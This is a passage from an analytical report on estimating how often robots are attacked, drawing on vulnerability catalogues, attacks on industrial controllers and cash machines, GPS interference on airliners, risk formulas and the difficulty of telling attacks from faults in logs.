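| People notice fewer attacks on robots | 1 | 3 |

Multiplying all the low values and all the high values together gives a range from 0.12 to 92 exploited flaws. This range is too wide if the differences are independent, since they are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. A better method is to write each range as a midpoint multiplied or divided by a factor. For example, the range from 1.2 to 15 becomes 4.2 multiplied or divided by 3.6. The product of the midpoints is 3.3. To combine the factors, we take their logarithms, square and add them, take the square root of the sum and convert the result back from a logarithm, which gives 6.3. The final range is 3.3 ÷ 6.3 to 3.3 × 6.3, or about 0.5 to 21 exploited flaws.

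### Looking for robot flaws in the catalogue

Radical Notion's *openrobotics Vulnerabilities* lists 34 CVEs since 2020 for Open Robotics, the organisation behind ROS. Public exploit code exists for 22 of them, but a partial check found none of the 34 in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

Finding none of the 34 flaws in the catalogue is weak evidence that attackers avoid robots. If each flaw had the ordinary 0.46% chance of being listed, there would be an 86% chance of finding none. Even if someone checked all 255 robot flaws, there would be a 31% chance of finding none under the same assumption.

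CISA's rules may also keep robot flaws off its list, because a flaw must have a CVE number and a clear remedy, such as an update, to be included. About half of the robot flaws have no confirmed fix. Another source may improve in time, because the security company Exein notes that manufacturers selling connected products in the EU have had to report actively exploited flaws since September 2026.

News reports are a poor substitute for a catalogue. The headline of TechRadar's *'Security of your network is essential to security of your robot'* claims that malware is targeting industrial robots, but the article describes a severe flaw in Universal Robots' software. According to the article, CISA had received no reports of attacks using the flaw when it became public. VicOne counted more than 20 "public Physical AI security incidents and vulnerability disclosures" over 18 months. Since the total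 combines attacks with flaws, we can't use it to estimate how often attackers use a flaw.

### Why a share of flaws isn't a rate per robot

Knowing that attackers use 1% of robot flaws wouldn't tell an owner how likely an attack on his robot is. The 1% is a share of flaws, and attackers may use one flaw against a single robot and another against a whole fleet. To get a rate per robot-year, we need three quantities:

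- *n*, the number of known flaws in a typical robot
- *e*, the chance that attackers use a given flaw at all during the year
- *p*, the chance that they use it against this particular robot, given that they use it at all

The expected number of attacks per robot-year is then n × e × p.

Cyentia's data suggest how widely *p* could vary. Half of all exploited flaws were never seen being exploited in more than 0.02% of organisations, while fewer than 5% reached more than 10% of organisations. Suppose a robot has five known flaws, each with a 1% chance of exploitation in a year (both numbers are invented). A *p* of 0.0002 would give 0.00001 attacks per robot-year, or one per 100,000 robot-years. A *p* of 0.1 would give 0.005, or one per 200.

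Neither value of *p* applies directly to robots. Cyentia's figures are for organisations, many of which presumably don't use the software in question, so the chance would be higher for those that do. The observations also include failed attempts, so the result needs to be multiplied by *s*, the chance that an attempt succeeds.

Direct evidence can rule out part of such a range. At the high end, 0.005 successful attacks per robot-year, the 260,000 robot-years of exposure from the Shark flaw would have led to about 1,300 takeovers, but there are no public reports of any. That rate is therefore unlikely for conspicuous attacks, though not for spying.

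The calculation also misses attacks that don't need a software flaw, including thefts of reused passwords. This gap can be large for industrial equipment. In a study of companies that supply water utilities, the security firm Securin found that Advantech had the most critical flaws, yet none of them was in CISA's catalogue. Unitronics had only two relevant security advisories, but attackers took over at least 75 of its controllers between November 2023 and January 2024, mostly through default or missing passwords (TechRadar's *'We need to stop confusing compliance with security'*).

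### Attacks on industrial equipment

Industrial controllers resemble robots in some ways that web servers don't. They move physical equipment, they often stay in use for many years, and a contractor may connect them to the internet without telling the owner. The relevant attacks are those that reach the machinery. If ransomware locks a factory's office computers and the managers halt the line, the attackers haven't controlled a robot, so a count of stopped factories would overstate how often attackers take over machines.

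In July 2026, attackers got into industrial controllers at water systems without using conventional software flaws. More than 30 systems in Minnesota lost control of equipment within two days, and at least 12 states reported similar incidents, according to TechRadar. This could count as more than 30 attacks or as one campaign. It could also count as no attacks with physical consequences, if that means damage or an interrupted water supply.

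Securin found 791 controllers of one model, the Rockwell MicroLogix 1400, still open to the internet on 17 November. If all the Minnesota victims had used that model, and about as many had been exposed in July, the attackers would have hit roughly 4% of the exposed controllers (30 ÷ 791). The true share could be much lower if the victims used several models, or higher if victims in other states are counted.

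Now suppose that one campaign like this happens each year and that 1% of industrial robots are equally exposed. Both assumptions are invented. The attack rate would be 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004 per robot-year, or one attack per 2,500 robot-years. Nearly all of the risk would fall on the exposed 1%, so the average would be misleading for almost every factory. Universal Robots says it didn't design its robots for direct internet access and that company firewalls typically prevent it. A factory could learn more about its own risk by checking whether its robots can be reached directly from the internet than from a more precise national average.

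Water systems may also attract different attackers than robots do. Interfering with a town's water can frighten the public, while stopping a robot that stacks boxes would get less attention. But a robot working near people may be more attractive to someone who wants to injure them. The July attacks are therefore better evidence of how quickly one group can reach many poorly protected machines than of how often such a group would choose robots.

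### From company breaches to robots

Many organisations measure how often companies are breached, but the yearly rate depends heavily on what counts as a breach. Surveys often ask about any breach or attack, including fraudulent emails, while insurers count claims, which usually require a loss larger than the part the customer has to pay.

Suppose that 400 of 1,000 companies notice a fraudulent email in a year, intruders get into the systems of 40, and 10 lose enough to make an insurance claim. A survey that counted fraudulent emails would report a rate of 40%, an insurer that counted claims would report 1%, and both would be correct. Real survey and claim rates can also differ because companies with a recent breach may be more willing to answer a survey, and companies that buy insurance may have better security.

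The closest figure for robots in this example is the 4% of companies with an intruder, but most intruders want email, payments or customer data. If one intrusion in 50 reached the robots (another invented figure), the rate would be 0.0008 per company-year. For a company with 20 robots, the rate per robot-year would also be 0.0008 if the intruder took over all of them, but 0.00004 if the intruder took over only one. None of this applies to robot vacuums in private homes, which are not on a company network.

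### Less money, younger fleets

One objection to all these classes is that criminals mostly want money, and a robot vacuum has little to steal. Garrity's data partly fit this view. Software for running websites accounted for a third of the newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck also saw attackers break into LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, collect login details and install programs that mine cryptocurrency.

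But an attacker can make money from a robot without stealing anything valuable from it. In a 2018 demonstration, the security company IOActive infected SoftBank's NAO and Pepper robots with ransomware, showing that criminals could demand payment to get robots working again (IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026)). A warehouse that loses thousands of dollars an hour when its robots stop would be a better target than a household with a broken vacuum. Money doesn't explain the Ecovacs takeovers, in which intruders used the robots to shout abuse and chase a dog. A low multiplier is reasonable for theft, but applying it to harassment or sabotage would be a mistake.

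Robot fleets are also young, so attackers have had little time to find targets and learn how they work. Recorded Future (2026), a threat intelligence company, expects the security weaknesses of humanoids to "scale massively" once companies rely on them for critical work. The history of ordinary software gives this forecast some support. Of the software flaws that attackers eventually use, half are first attacked more than 139 days after publication. According to Cyentia, 38% of current exploitation attempts target flaws that are more than ten years old. If many robot flaws are never fixed, robots sold this year could still be open to attack through them in the late 2030s.

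Because the robotics industry is young, the current rate could also overstate future rates. Manufacturers may learn to give each robot its own password and to sign their updates, as older parts of the computer industry did. The fleets that eventually matter most may also have professional security staff, while most of today's robot vacuums belong to households that don't.

### AI tools that find robot flaws

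Past rates may not hold if attacks become easier. In March 2026 Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues published a test of CAI, an AI hacking tool from Alias Robotics, on a Hookii robot lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton from Hypershell and a HOBOT window-cleaning robot. The tool received only each product's name. It looked for network connections, tested them for weaknesses and helped write working attacks. Human operators guided it and stepped in when the tests reached the manufacturers' servers.

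The team found 38 flaws in about 7 hours, a task estimated to take human experts 33 hours. On the lawnmower, CAI found an open debugging service that gave full control of the machine, then used a password stored there to reach Hookii's server. The server still had its default administrator password, and the team could use the server to see 267 connected lawnmowers and send commands to any of them.

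The server's records also showed that an outside client had stayed connected for 49 days and downloaded about 725 megabytes of data. The client could have been an intruder, a business partner of Hookii, or a customer running his own software. The case shows that a real attack may be visible only to someone who breaks in later.

The speed-up is smaller than the paper's summary suggests. CAI was about five times faster than the 33 hours of expert work that the paper uses for comparison, whereas the summary describes flaws that would previously have taken months to find. In the only direct comparison, a separate human team examined the exoskeleton and got similar results in about 5 hours. The researchers also say that their times aren't controlled measurements.

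It is unclear how much CAI would help a beginner. The paper claims that anyone with access to such tools can now automate this work, but experienced robot hackers supervised the tests, and no novices tried to repeat them. Alias Robotics also sells a defence product for robots, so it gains if buyers believe the danger has grown.

IOActive's account compares the new results with earlier ones, but it isn't independent confirmation, because its author also worked on the paper and the company sells security assessments. In 2017, he and a colleague found nearly 50 flaws in more than a dozen robots, about four per robot, compared with almost 13 per robot in the new study. AI may explain the increase, but the newer robots may also have been less secure or the search more thorough. Missing passwords and unsigned updates turned up in both studies.

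The shares at the start of this section don't include the 38 flaws, because Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues chose not to request CVE numbers for them, arguing that the CVE system does little to get robots fixed. Without those numbers, CISA couldn't list the flaws even if attackers used all 38.

Finding flaws five times faster also doesn't imply five times as many attacks. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours, an invented figure, and finding the flaw takes 33 of them. Cutting those 33 hours to 7 reduces the total to 74, a saving of about a quarter. The saving would be larger if AI also sped up the rest of the work. AI could also matter more for people who previously couldn't find a flaw at all.

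So far, data on ordinary software show no rise in attacks to match the surge in known flaws. Garrity found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws (CVEs) within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about the same as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, or 1.3%, close to the overall share of 1.4%.

This evidence reflects defenders' use of AI more than attackers'. Researchers had published those 1,061 flaws, often so that somebody could fix them, whereas a criminal who finds a flaw with AI has good reason to keep it secret. The figures also end in June 2026, and the monthly number of new CVEs more than doubled between then and October. Attackers may not have exploited these newer flaws yet. A range based on a rate from 2025 or earlier should therefore extend further above that rate than below it,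 especially for robots whose makers don't fix known flaws.

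## Rates borrowed from physical security

Statistics on software flaws don't cover attackers who use a crowbar, an explosive or a radio transmitter. Better records of such attacks exist for cash machines, which stand unattended in public like many robots, and for airliners, whose equipment logs each loss of satellite navigation. Analysts know both the exposure and the number of events in these cases, so they can calculate a rate directly.

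### Attacks on cash machines

The European Association for Secure Transactions (EAST), an industry body, collects figures on crime against cash machines. *European terminal fraud attacks double* (nocash.ro, 2025) reproduces its release for 2024, which covers 19 countries with about 296,000 machines. Criminals physically attacked these machines 5,953 times that year, or about 0.02 times per machine. The rate varies widely by kind of attack.

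| What the count covers | Attacks in 2024 | Attacks per machine-year | Machine-years per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosions that yielded cash (about 60%) | About 360 | 0.0012 | 820 |
| All explosive attacks | 602 | 0.0020 | 490 |
| All physical attacks | 5,953 | 0.020 | 50 |
| Physical attacks plus cash trapping | 15,764 | 0.053 | 19 |

In cash trapping, a thief fits a device that holds back the notes a customer has asked for. EAST counts this as fraud, but the thief has to tamper with the machine in person, so an analyst estimating how often delivery robots are tampered with might reasonably include it. For violent attacks, even 0.02 per machine-year is probably too high. Explosions and thefts of whole machines or their contents make up only a fifth of the physical attacks, or 0.004 per machine-year, and the release doesn't say what the rest were.

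EAST's figures are also incomplete, because some countries supplied only partial information. The release reports €8.56 million in losses from explosive attacks across all 19 countries. In Germany alone, thieves took about €13.4 million that year, according to the German government's reply to a parliamentary question, *Sprengung von Geldautomaten in den Jahren von 2005 bis 2025* (2026). The attack counts may have gaps too, so it seems safer to treat these rates as minimums.

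The German reply lists 269 attacks with explosives in 2024. Thieves got cash in 144 of them, a success rate, *s*, of 54%, but failed attacks also matter for safety. dpa's *Geldautomatensprenger gehen 2026 in Hessen bislang leer aus* (2026) reports that thieves had attacked six cash machines in the German state of Hesse and got no money. Three of the machines still exploded, and such a blast can throw pieces of wall through the air.

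The chain *a* × *s* × *h* leaves out this kind of harm, because *h* is the chance of harm from a successful attack. If *f* is the chance that a failed attempt hurts someone, the full harm rate is

a × [s × h + (1 − s) × f]

When half of all attempts fail and failures are as dangerous as successes, leaving out *f* halves the estimate. Estimates for robots could be too low for the same reason. If a thief drags a delivery robot into the road and then gives up, the theft has failed, but a cyclist may still hit the robot.

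### When thieves change method or country

The rate of attacks on cash machines can change greatly within a few years. In Germany, explosive attacks fell from a peak of 496 in 2022 to 269 in 2024 and 115 in 2025 up to November, according to police figures that HotNews.ro's *Versiunea modernă a jafului bancar, bazată pe vasta rețea de ATM-uri* relayed from Reuters. An analyst who used the 2022 figure to estimate attacks in 2025 would have been too high by a factor of about four.

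German banks have added dye that ruins the notes, machines that fill the room with fog, and night-time locks. The insurer R+V, which covers about a quarter of German cash machines, credits the banks' precautions for the fall (Lauer 2026, *R+V*). Arrests also seem to have mattered. Berlin's government, the Berliner Senat, attributes a drop from 44 explosions in 2024 to six in 2025 largely to the conviction of a group behind a series of attacks and to other completed investigations. A few people can account for much of a local rate, as with the man who egged robotaxis in Denver.

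Attacks can also change exposure. Germany's banking associations deny that the fall in attacks was due to there being fewer cash machines, but according to DAS INVESTMENT's *Geldautomatensprengungen* (2026), a spokesman for the savings banks said in 2023 that explosions were one reason for removing machines. If banks remove the machines at greatest risk, the attack rate for the rest falls even though thieves are just as active. The same would happen if a delivery company withdrew its robots from a hostile neighbourhood.

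Some gangs moved to Austria. Vienna.at (2025) reported 13 explosive attacks there in each of 2023 and 2024. Austria's interior ministry, the BMI, counted 29 in 2025, of which 14 failed, and traced the attacks to one group. Germany's federal police thought the increase was probably displacement, in which protection in one place pushes attacks to another. Prosecutors said that a Dutchman who had robbed machines near Frankfurt in 2023 later blew up others in Vienna.

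The displacement to Austria looks small. Austria had 16 more attacks in 2025 than in 2024, which is about a tenth of Germany's decrease of 154 by November. The total displacement could be larger, because gangs may have gone to other countries or taken up other crimes.

Thieves also switch between explosives and software. European countries reported 192 malware and similar electronic attacks on cash machines in 2017, up from 58 the year before (ATM Marketplace, *ATM logical attacks, losses across Europe soar 230 percent in 2017*, 2018). EAST counted three in 2024. But in the United States, the FBI's *Increase in Malware Enabled ATM Jackpotting Incidents Across United States* (2026) reports more than 700 incidents in 2025 in which criminals made machines pay out without a genuine transaction. That is over a third of the 1,900 reported since 2020.

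A method of attack can return shortly after agencies stop reporting it. Germany's federal police left technical manipulation out of their annual report from 2023, citing falling case numbers (BKA's *Angriffe auf Geldautomaten*), and EAST said it would probably stop reporting malware attacks from 2025. If the American method spread to Europe, these reports could miss it. A register of attacks on robots should therefore keep counting categories that have fallen to zero.

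San Francisco's robotaxis suffered about 0.08 known attacks per robot-year, four times the rate of physical attacks on European cash machines, although the cars carry no cash. Two kinds of machine in public places are too few to establish a general rule, but their attack rates make a rate as low as one attack per 10,000 robot-years hard to believe for a robot that works alone on a busy street. The cash-machine rate is of little use for robots indoors, and the 54% success rate doesn't apply to robots at all, because it measures how well a safe protects banknotes.

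### Satellite navigation on airliners

Jamming or spoofing can disrupt the satellite navigation systems, such as GPS, that airliners use. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, collects flight data from more than 300 operators. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) gives a provisional rate of 57.1 losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2025, compared with 56.1 in 2024 and 28.1 in 2021.

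Not all of these losses are caused by attacks. Solar storms, reflections from buildings and faulty television transmitters can also interrupt the signal. IATA considers armed forces the most significant source of deliberate interference, but a military jammer near a war zone may be aimed at drones and disrupt an airliner's signal unintentionally. By the definitions used here, that isn't an attack on the airliner. If a civilian delivery drone lost its position for the same reason, a safety estimate would need to count that separately, as harm from an attack on another target.

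The data come from equipment on the aircraft, so they don't depend on a pilot filing a report. IATA's *GPS Signal Interference* (2025) gives a rate of only 0.77 airline-reported events per 1,000 flights between January 2023 and September 2024. The rate of recorded losses in those years was 50 to 70 times higher. Part of this gap comes from losses with natural causes and from differences between the two datasets, but an analyst who borrowed the reported rate would probably get an estimate that was far too low.

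Interference is concentrated in certain regions, including the Black Sea, the eastern Mediterranean, the Middle East and the Baltic, but the affected regions change over time. IATA has also found hotspots around Delhi, Mumbai and Yangon, and IATA-ALTA's *GNSS Signal Interference LATAM-CAR Region* (2026) describes a sharp rise since September 2025 in the airspace of Mexico, Panama, Colombia, Venezuela and the Caribbean.

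A world average hides how unevenly the losses are spread. If, hypothetically, 90% of them happened on 10% of flights, the rate would be about 514 per 1,000 flights on the affected routes and 6 on the others, and the average of 57 would be far from both. Growth rates have the same problem. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ cites an IATA figure that interference rose by 193% between 2023 and 2025 across regions that include Eastern Europe and the Middle East, whereas the rate of recorded losses across all flights in IATA's programme rose by 43%.

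For a delivery drone, the regional pattern is more useful than the rate per flight, because the drone may make five-kilometre flights over the same suburb all year, while an airliner may cross several countries in one flight. Applying the rate of 57.1 per 1,000 flights to the drone's thousands of short trips would predict hundreds of signal losses a year, even in a town where nobody has ever used a jammer.

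The chance of harm, *h*, transfers even less well. IATA (2026) reports roughly 3 to 4 turboprop accidents, from all causes, per million flights. If turboprops lose GPS as often as the average aircraft, they have about 57,000 losses per million flights, so fewer than one loss in 14,000 can have led to an accident. Airliners can fall back on radio beacons, inertial sensors and two pilots, but a small drone may have none of these.

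### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Some attacks are so rare that there is nothing to divide by the exposure. Counter-terrorism planners in the United States have had this problem with power stations, ports and stadiums, most of which terrorists have never attacked. They have often ranked targets with the formula

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability that someone attacks the target in a given period, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the expected loss if it does. The formula closely resembles *a* × *s* × *h*. The main difference is the source of the numbers, since planners without a record of attacks have to ask experts to estimate the threat.

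The formula's weakest assumption is that the threat stays the same when the defence changes. An attacker who sees guards at one site can go to another, whereas a sea wall doesn't change where a storm goes.

Suppose a robot company has two depots and suffers one attack a year, always at depot A. The numbers here are invented. An attack on A succeeds 80% of the time and then costs $100,000. An attack on B would succeed 50% of the time and cost $80,000. The expected damage per attack is $80,000 at A and $40,000 at B, and the attacker picks the depot where he expects to do more damage. The company can afford enough guards to lower the chance of success by a total of 60 percentage points, all at one depot or divided between the two.

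| Guards | Expected damage if he attacks A | Expected damage if he attacks B | Yearly loss if he keeps attacking A | Yearly loss if he picks the better target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $80,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| All at A | $20,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| 49 points at A, 11 at B | $31,000 | $31,000 | $31,000 | $31,000 |

If the threat is fixed at one attack a year on A and none on B, the best plan under the formula is to put every guard at A, with a predicted loss of $20,000. The attacker then moves to B and causes a loss of $40,000. Dividing the guards is the better plan, but it ranks lower under the formula because protecting a depot that nobody has attacked yet doesn't reduce the predicted loss.

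Real attackers don't all behave like this one. If nine out of ten gave up when they saw the guards at A and the tenth went to B, roughly the proportion suggested by the evidence from Germany and Austria, the expected loss would be only $4,000. Assuming a fixed threat can therefore overstate the remaining risk as well as understate it.

The factors also depend on each other, so multiplying their averages can give the wrong answer. Suppose half of a fleet runs old software, and attackers look for it. Each old robot has a 9% chance of being attacked in a year, and an attack on it has a 90% chance of succeeding. For the updated robots, the chances are 1% and 10%. Multiplying the fleet's average threat (5%) by its average vulnerability (50%) gives a 2.5% chance of a successful attack per robot. The correct average is 4.1%, because most attacks are on the more vulnerable robots. The same method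 can overestimate the risk when the most attractive targets have the best protection.

Scores can make the problem worse. Experts who don't want to state a probability may rate each factor from 1 to 5, and someone then multiplies the ratings. For example, 1 might mean a probability below 20%, 2 might mean 20% to 40%, and so on up to 5. The robots in this example are hypothetical and would do equal damage.

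| Robot | Threat | Vulnerability | Product of scores | Actual probability of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 21% (score 2) | 41% (score 3) | 6 | 8.6% |
| Y | 19% (score 1) | 99% (score 5) | 5 | 18.8% |

X ranks first by score, although Y is more than twice as likely to suffer a successful attack. The order would be wrong even if every expert had chosen every rating correctly. Finer scales reduce the problem, but rating on a hundred-step scale takes nearly the same judgement as estimating a probability, so the experts might as well give the probability.

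### Modelling the attacker's choice

None of this rules out using probabilities for attacks by intelligent people. An analyst can calculate the threat from the attacker's options instead of asking an expert to supply it, and recalculate it for every defence under consideration. The attacker doesn't have to be perfectly rational or well informed either. In the example of the two depots, suppose he chooses each depot with a probability proportional to the damage he expects to do there. With all the guards at A, he attacks A a third of the time and B two thirds of the time, so the expected loss is

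(1/3 × $20,000) + (2/3 × $40,000) ≈ $33,000

Dividing the guards still gives about $31,000. The same plan is still better, but its advantage has shrunk from about $9,000 to about $2,000, which is useful to know before paying for guards at a second site.

I find this defence of probabilistic methods convincing for comparing protections, but much less convincing for predicting a rate. The model takes one attack a year as an input and calculates only where it lands. It also requires an assumption about what the attacker wants. A bank can assume that most people who blow up cash machines want cash, but a model of thieves looking for valuable data would not have predicted the Ecovacs takeovers.

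Any decision about how much to spend on protection implies an assumption about how common and harmful attacks are, even if nobody puts a number on the threat. A company that spends nothing, for example, is acting as if attacks were rare or harmless. Writing the assumption down at least lets someone else dispute it.

### Testing against a specified attacker

Nuclear security mostly avoids estimating how often attacks happen. Instead, a regulator sets a design basis threat, which describes the attackers a site must be able to stop, including how many there are, what weapons and tools they carry, what they know and whether an employee helps them. The operator must show that its fences, guards and procedures would defeat them. In the United States, teams of mock attackers test this in exercises at nuclear power plants.

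The same approach could work for robots. For a household robot, the specified attacker might be someone who

- owns the same model and has taken it apart
- has an ordinary customer account with the manufacturer
- has a list of passwords leaked from other websites
- can spend ten minutes within Bluetooth range of the victim's home
- has no help from the manufacturer's staff.

Testers would then try to move the victim's robot or see through its camera. Shark vacuums, the DJI Romo and Unitree's G1 EDU would all have failed this test because of the flaws described earlier. A manufacturer could have found each of those flaws this way without estimating how many people might try the attack.

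The main advantage of testing a robot against a described attacker is that the result doesn't depend on public reports. Undetected spying doesn't make the result look better, and the test doesn't become obsolete when attackers switch to another brand. Buyers can also compare two robots tested against the same attacker, provided the description is public. Nuclear regulators keep many details of their attacker descriptions secret, which would be awkward for a product sold in shops.

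For obstruction of a robotaxi, the description also has to define a successful defence. A sensible requirement might be that the doors stay locked, the passengers can reach a human operator and the car leaves as soon as it has a safe way out.

Passing the test is little evidence of how a robot would fare against attackers who fall outside the description. A robot that resists someone for ten minutes may fail after an hour, and the test doesn't measure how many people would spend the hour. The choice of ten minutes also depends on a judgement about frequency, since a regulator who thought hour-long attacks were common would presumably have included them. Deciding which attackers to include therefore partly brings back the frequency estimate that the method seems to avoid. For nuclear sites, where a single successful attack could be catastrophic, it makes sense to include attackers who may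 never come, but a manufacturer of $300 vacuums can't do that for every product.

A buyer also can't turn a pass into a number of attacks per year, because the test gives evidence about *s* for one kind of attacker and none about *a*. Suppose a regulator is considering a protection that costs $20 per robot per year in a country with a million robots, again with invented figures. The robots would pass the same test whether the protection prevents 100 takeovers a year, at $200,000 each, or only one, at $20 million.

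## Telling an attack from a fault in the logs

The regulator weighing the $20 protection could ask manufacturers to search their logs for takeovers. Robots record a lot, and an intruder often leaves some trace, but the operator has to recognise it. A robot that drives into a wall because somebody falsified its position can leave the same record as one whose receiver broke. If operators record attacks as breakdowns, or blame hackers for breakdowns, the count of attacks will be too low or too high.

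### What a robot records and what goes missing

A drone's log usually holds readings from its motion sensors, compass, barometer and satellite receiver, as well as the commands it received, its control settings and the signals it sent to its motors. If a robot uses its manufacturer's cloud service, the servers may also keep records of logins and network connections. A robot that runs on an AI model may store the images and words given to the model and the actions it produced.

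*UAV-SEAD* (2026), a dataset of drone anomalies, distinguishes a fault, which is a defect in the system, from an anomaly, which is a deviation from expected behaviour. Logs mostly record anomalies, so someone has to work out whether a fault, an attack or something else, such as a gust of wind, caused them.

Logs are often too incomplete to tell an attack from a fault. Choi, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *RVPLAYER*, calculated that a drone running the open-source flight software ArduPilot would produce 5.3 GB of data a day if it logged every type of message. A 32 GB card would fill up in six days, after which the software deletes old entries. Writing to the card also has a low priority, so the software skips it when the processor is busy. In one real flight with two detailed logging options switched on, 85.6% of the log events were missing.

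Other evidence is never logged or is lost in the crash. Standard flight logs record a drone's position and speed but not which parts of its program ran, according to *From Control Model to Program* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2020). Georgia Tech describes a drone that crashes in a remote field, destroying the onboard computer that held the data. On industrial robots, an attacker who changes the controller's settings can spoil the robot's movements while its logs look normal, according to *ViSTR-GP* (2025). Login records identify an account, not a person, so they can't distinguish the owner from an attacker using a reused password like those Ecovacs blamed.

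### Why a broken sensor can look like an attack

If a delivery robot's satellite receiver puts it three metres to the left of its true position, the cause could be a spoofer or a tall building reflecting the signal. The log shows the same numbers either way. *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020), a paper on industrial control systems, notes that most methods for detecting sensor attacks can't tell an attack from a faulty reading. They can also raise false alarms. In a simulation in *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies* (2020), an earlier method signalled a cyberattack when the only problem was a fault in an actuator, a part that moves the machine.

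The timing of an error can help distinguish an attack from a fault. A GPS receiver whose signal is blocked by a building usually recovers in the next street, whereas an error that begins seconds after a login from a new address is more suspicious. Comparing sensors can help identify which one is wrong, but not whether an attack or a fault caused the error. For example, if the wheels and gyroscope show the robot going straight while the receiver shows it turning, the receiver is probably wrong.

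When several parts of a robot fail together, the cause could be an intruder or an ordinary bug. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) cites a study of 221 bugs in systems that use ROS, a robot software framework. The study found that failures often spread across several programs even when the mistake was in a single file. The same failure on many machines is also ambiguous. If a thousand robot vacuums start moving at 3 a.m., that rules out worn parts, but the cause could be either an attack or a bad software update.

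In *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed (2026) simulated four oil wells with 15 instruments and trained a classifier to attribute each sensor deviation to a fault, the weather or an attack. Most simulated faults affected one instrument, weather effects followed temperature and dust, and most attacks hit several instruments that shared a gateway.

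The system detected every attack in the main test, typically within 1.7 hours. It correctly identified the cause of only 42% of attacks when the alarm went off, and of 73% six hours later. It labelled about 16% of the six-hour stretches of data with a fault as attacks, and 14% of those with an attack as faults. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because Aljumaily and colleagues had made certain faults and attacks statistically similar. They also simulated an attacker who kept the false readings consistent with the physics of the wells. The system detected these attacks in 45% of episodes but almost never classified them as attacks.

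The percentages come from simulated oil wells, so they don't transfer to robots. The improvement over six hours probably carries over in some form, since more data gives more chances to see a pattern. But an investigator may not get six hours of data from a robot that hits a wall ten seconds after the first false reading.

Software logs can add evidence that sensor readings lack. In *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a method for using logs from software that manages solar panels, batteries and other small power sources. The method starts from the measurement named in an incident report. It traces the data back to where it entered the program and forward to the commands it influenced, then compares that path with patterns typical of faults and of attacks. They tested it on five chosen cases,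 including one meant to show how the method can name the wrong cause. These cases show that the method can work, but they don't give an error rate.

### Sabotage that looked like breakdowns

The best-known misdiagnoses come from industrial plants. In early 2000, pumps in the sewage system of Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia, stopped when they should have been running, alarms didn't reach the operators, and raw sewage ran into parks and waterways. The radio-control system was new, so engineers first suspected a fault in the installation.

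One engineer traced false messages to the identification number of pumping station 14. He checked the station, found it working properly and gave it a new number, so any further message from "station 14" had to come from somebody else. This gave him evidence that the old logs could not, because a faulty station would use the new number, while an intruder unaware of the change would still use the old one. Police later caught Vitek Boden, who had worked for the contractor that installed the system, with a computer and radio equipment in his car.

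Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. The attackers hid this by having the worm show operators readings from normal operation. Centrifuges of that type often broke down anyway, so the engineers could attribute the failures to ordinary faults.

In June 2017 a safety controller shut down part of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The people who examined the shutdown treated it as an equipment fault, and the plant restarted with intruders still in its network. After another shutdown in August, investigators found Triton, malware written to reprogram the safety controllers. The attackers apparently hadn't meant to stop the plant, so if their code had worked as intended, there might have been no anomaly to investigate.

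These cases are known because someone eventually found the real cause. Uncorrected misdiagnoses are still listed as faults in the maintenance records, so these cases don't show how common the mistake is.

### Breakdowns that looked like sabotage

In November 2011, after a water pump failed in Illinois, a state intelligence centre reported that hackers had broken into the utility's control system. The logs showed a login from a Russian internet address about five months before the failure. A contractor on holiday in Russia had connected at the utility's request. Federal investigators found no evidence of an intrusion. The login record was accurate, and the contractor could have explained it over the phone.

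The cause is less certain in Oldsmar, Florida. In February 2021 an operator at the city's water plant saw the cursor move across his screen and raise the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, to more than a hundred times its normal level. He changed it back, and the sheriff announced that someone had hacked the plant. Two years later the former city manager said that an employee had probably done it by mistake, and the FBI said it could not confirm a targeted intrusion. A count of attacks based on 2021 news reports would have included Oldsmar, and most people who read those reports probably never saw the later statements.

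### Robots that misbehaved for unknown reasons

In October 2018, dozens of drones fell out of a light show over Hong Kong's harbour, and the organisers blamed jamming of the satellite signal. The drones' logs could confirm that they lost the signal, but drones don't record who was transmitting or why, so the logs couldn't show whether this was an attack.

Two videos of the Unitree H1, a humanoid robot, set off similar rumours in 2025. In one, which appeared in May, an H1 thrashes its arms in what looks like a factory or test site while engineers back away. In the other, filmed at a festival in February, an H1 seems to lunge at the crowd. Failure First, a blog about failures of embodied AI, lists a software fault, a test gone wrong, a control failure and unauthorised access as possible explanations of the May video. It includes unauthorised access because researchers had found ways to take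 over Unitree robots, but it gives no evidence that anybody used them on this one. Unitree published no explanation.

Humanoids also thrash about with no attacker involved. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events*, an AI-generated summary in its incident monitor, describes robots that lost control, hit barriers and broke at the waist in August 2026, and attributes this to technical failures. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 1,000 incidents of thrashing is an attack, and that an attack is twice as likely as a fault to produce a video like the one from the factory. The video would then raise the probability of an attack only from 0.1% to 0.2%. A known flaw in the robot is a reason to start with a higher probability of an attack, but it can't replace evidence about the incident itself.

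### An allowance for brief faults

One way to reduce false alarms is to tell the detector how often each sensor normally goes wrong. In 2015 Park, Ivanov and colleagues, in *Sensor Attack Detection in the Presence of Transient Faults*, did this for sensors that measure the same thing, such as a vehicle's speed. Each sensor *i* gets an error margin, ε, and an allowance: it may exceed its margin at most *e* times in any *w* readings. The detector never knows the true speed, so it compares the readings, *y*, in pairs:

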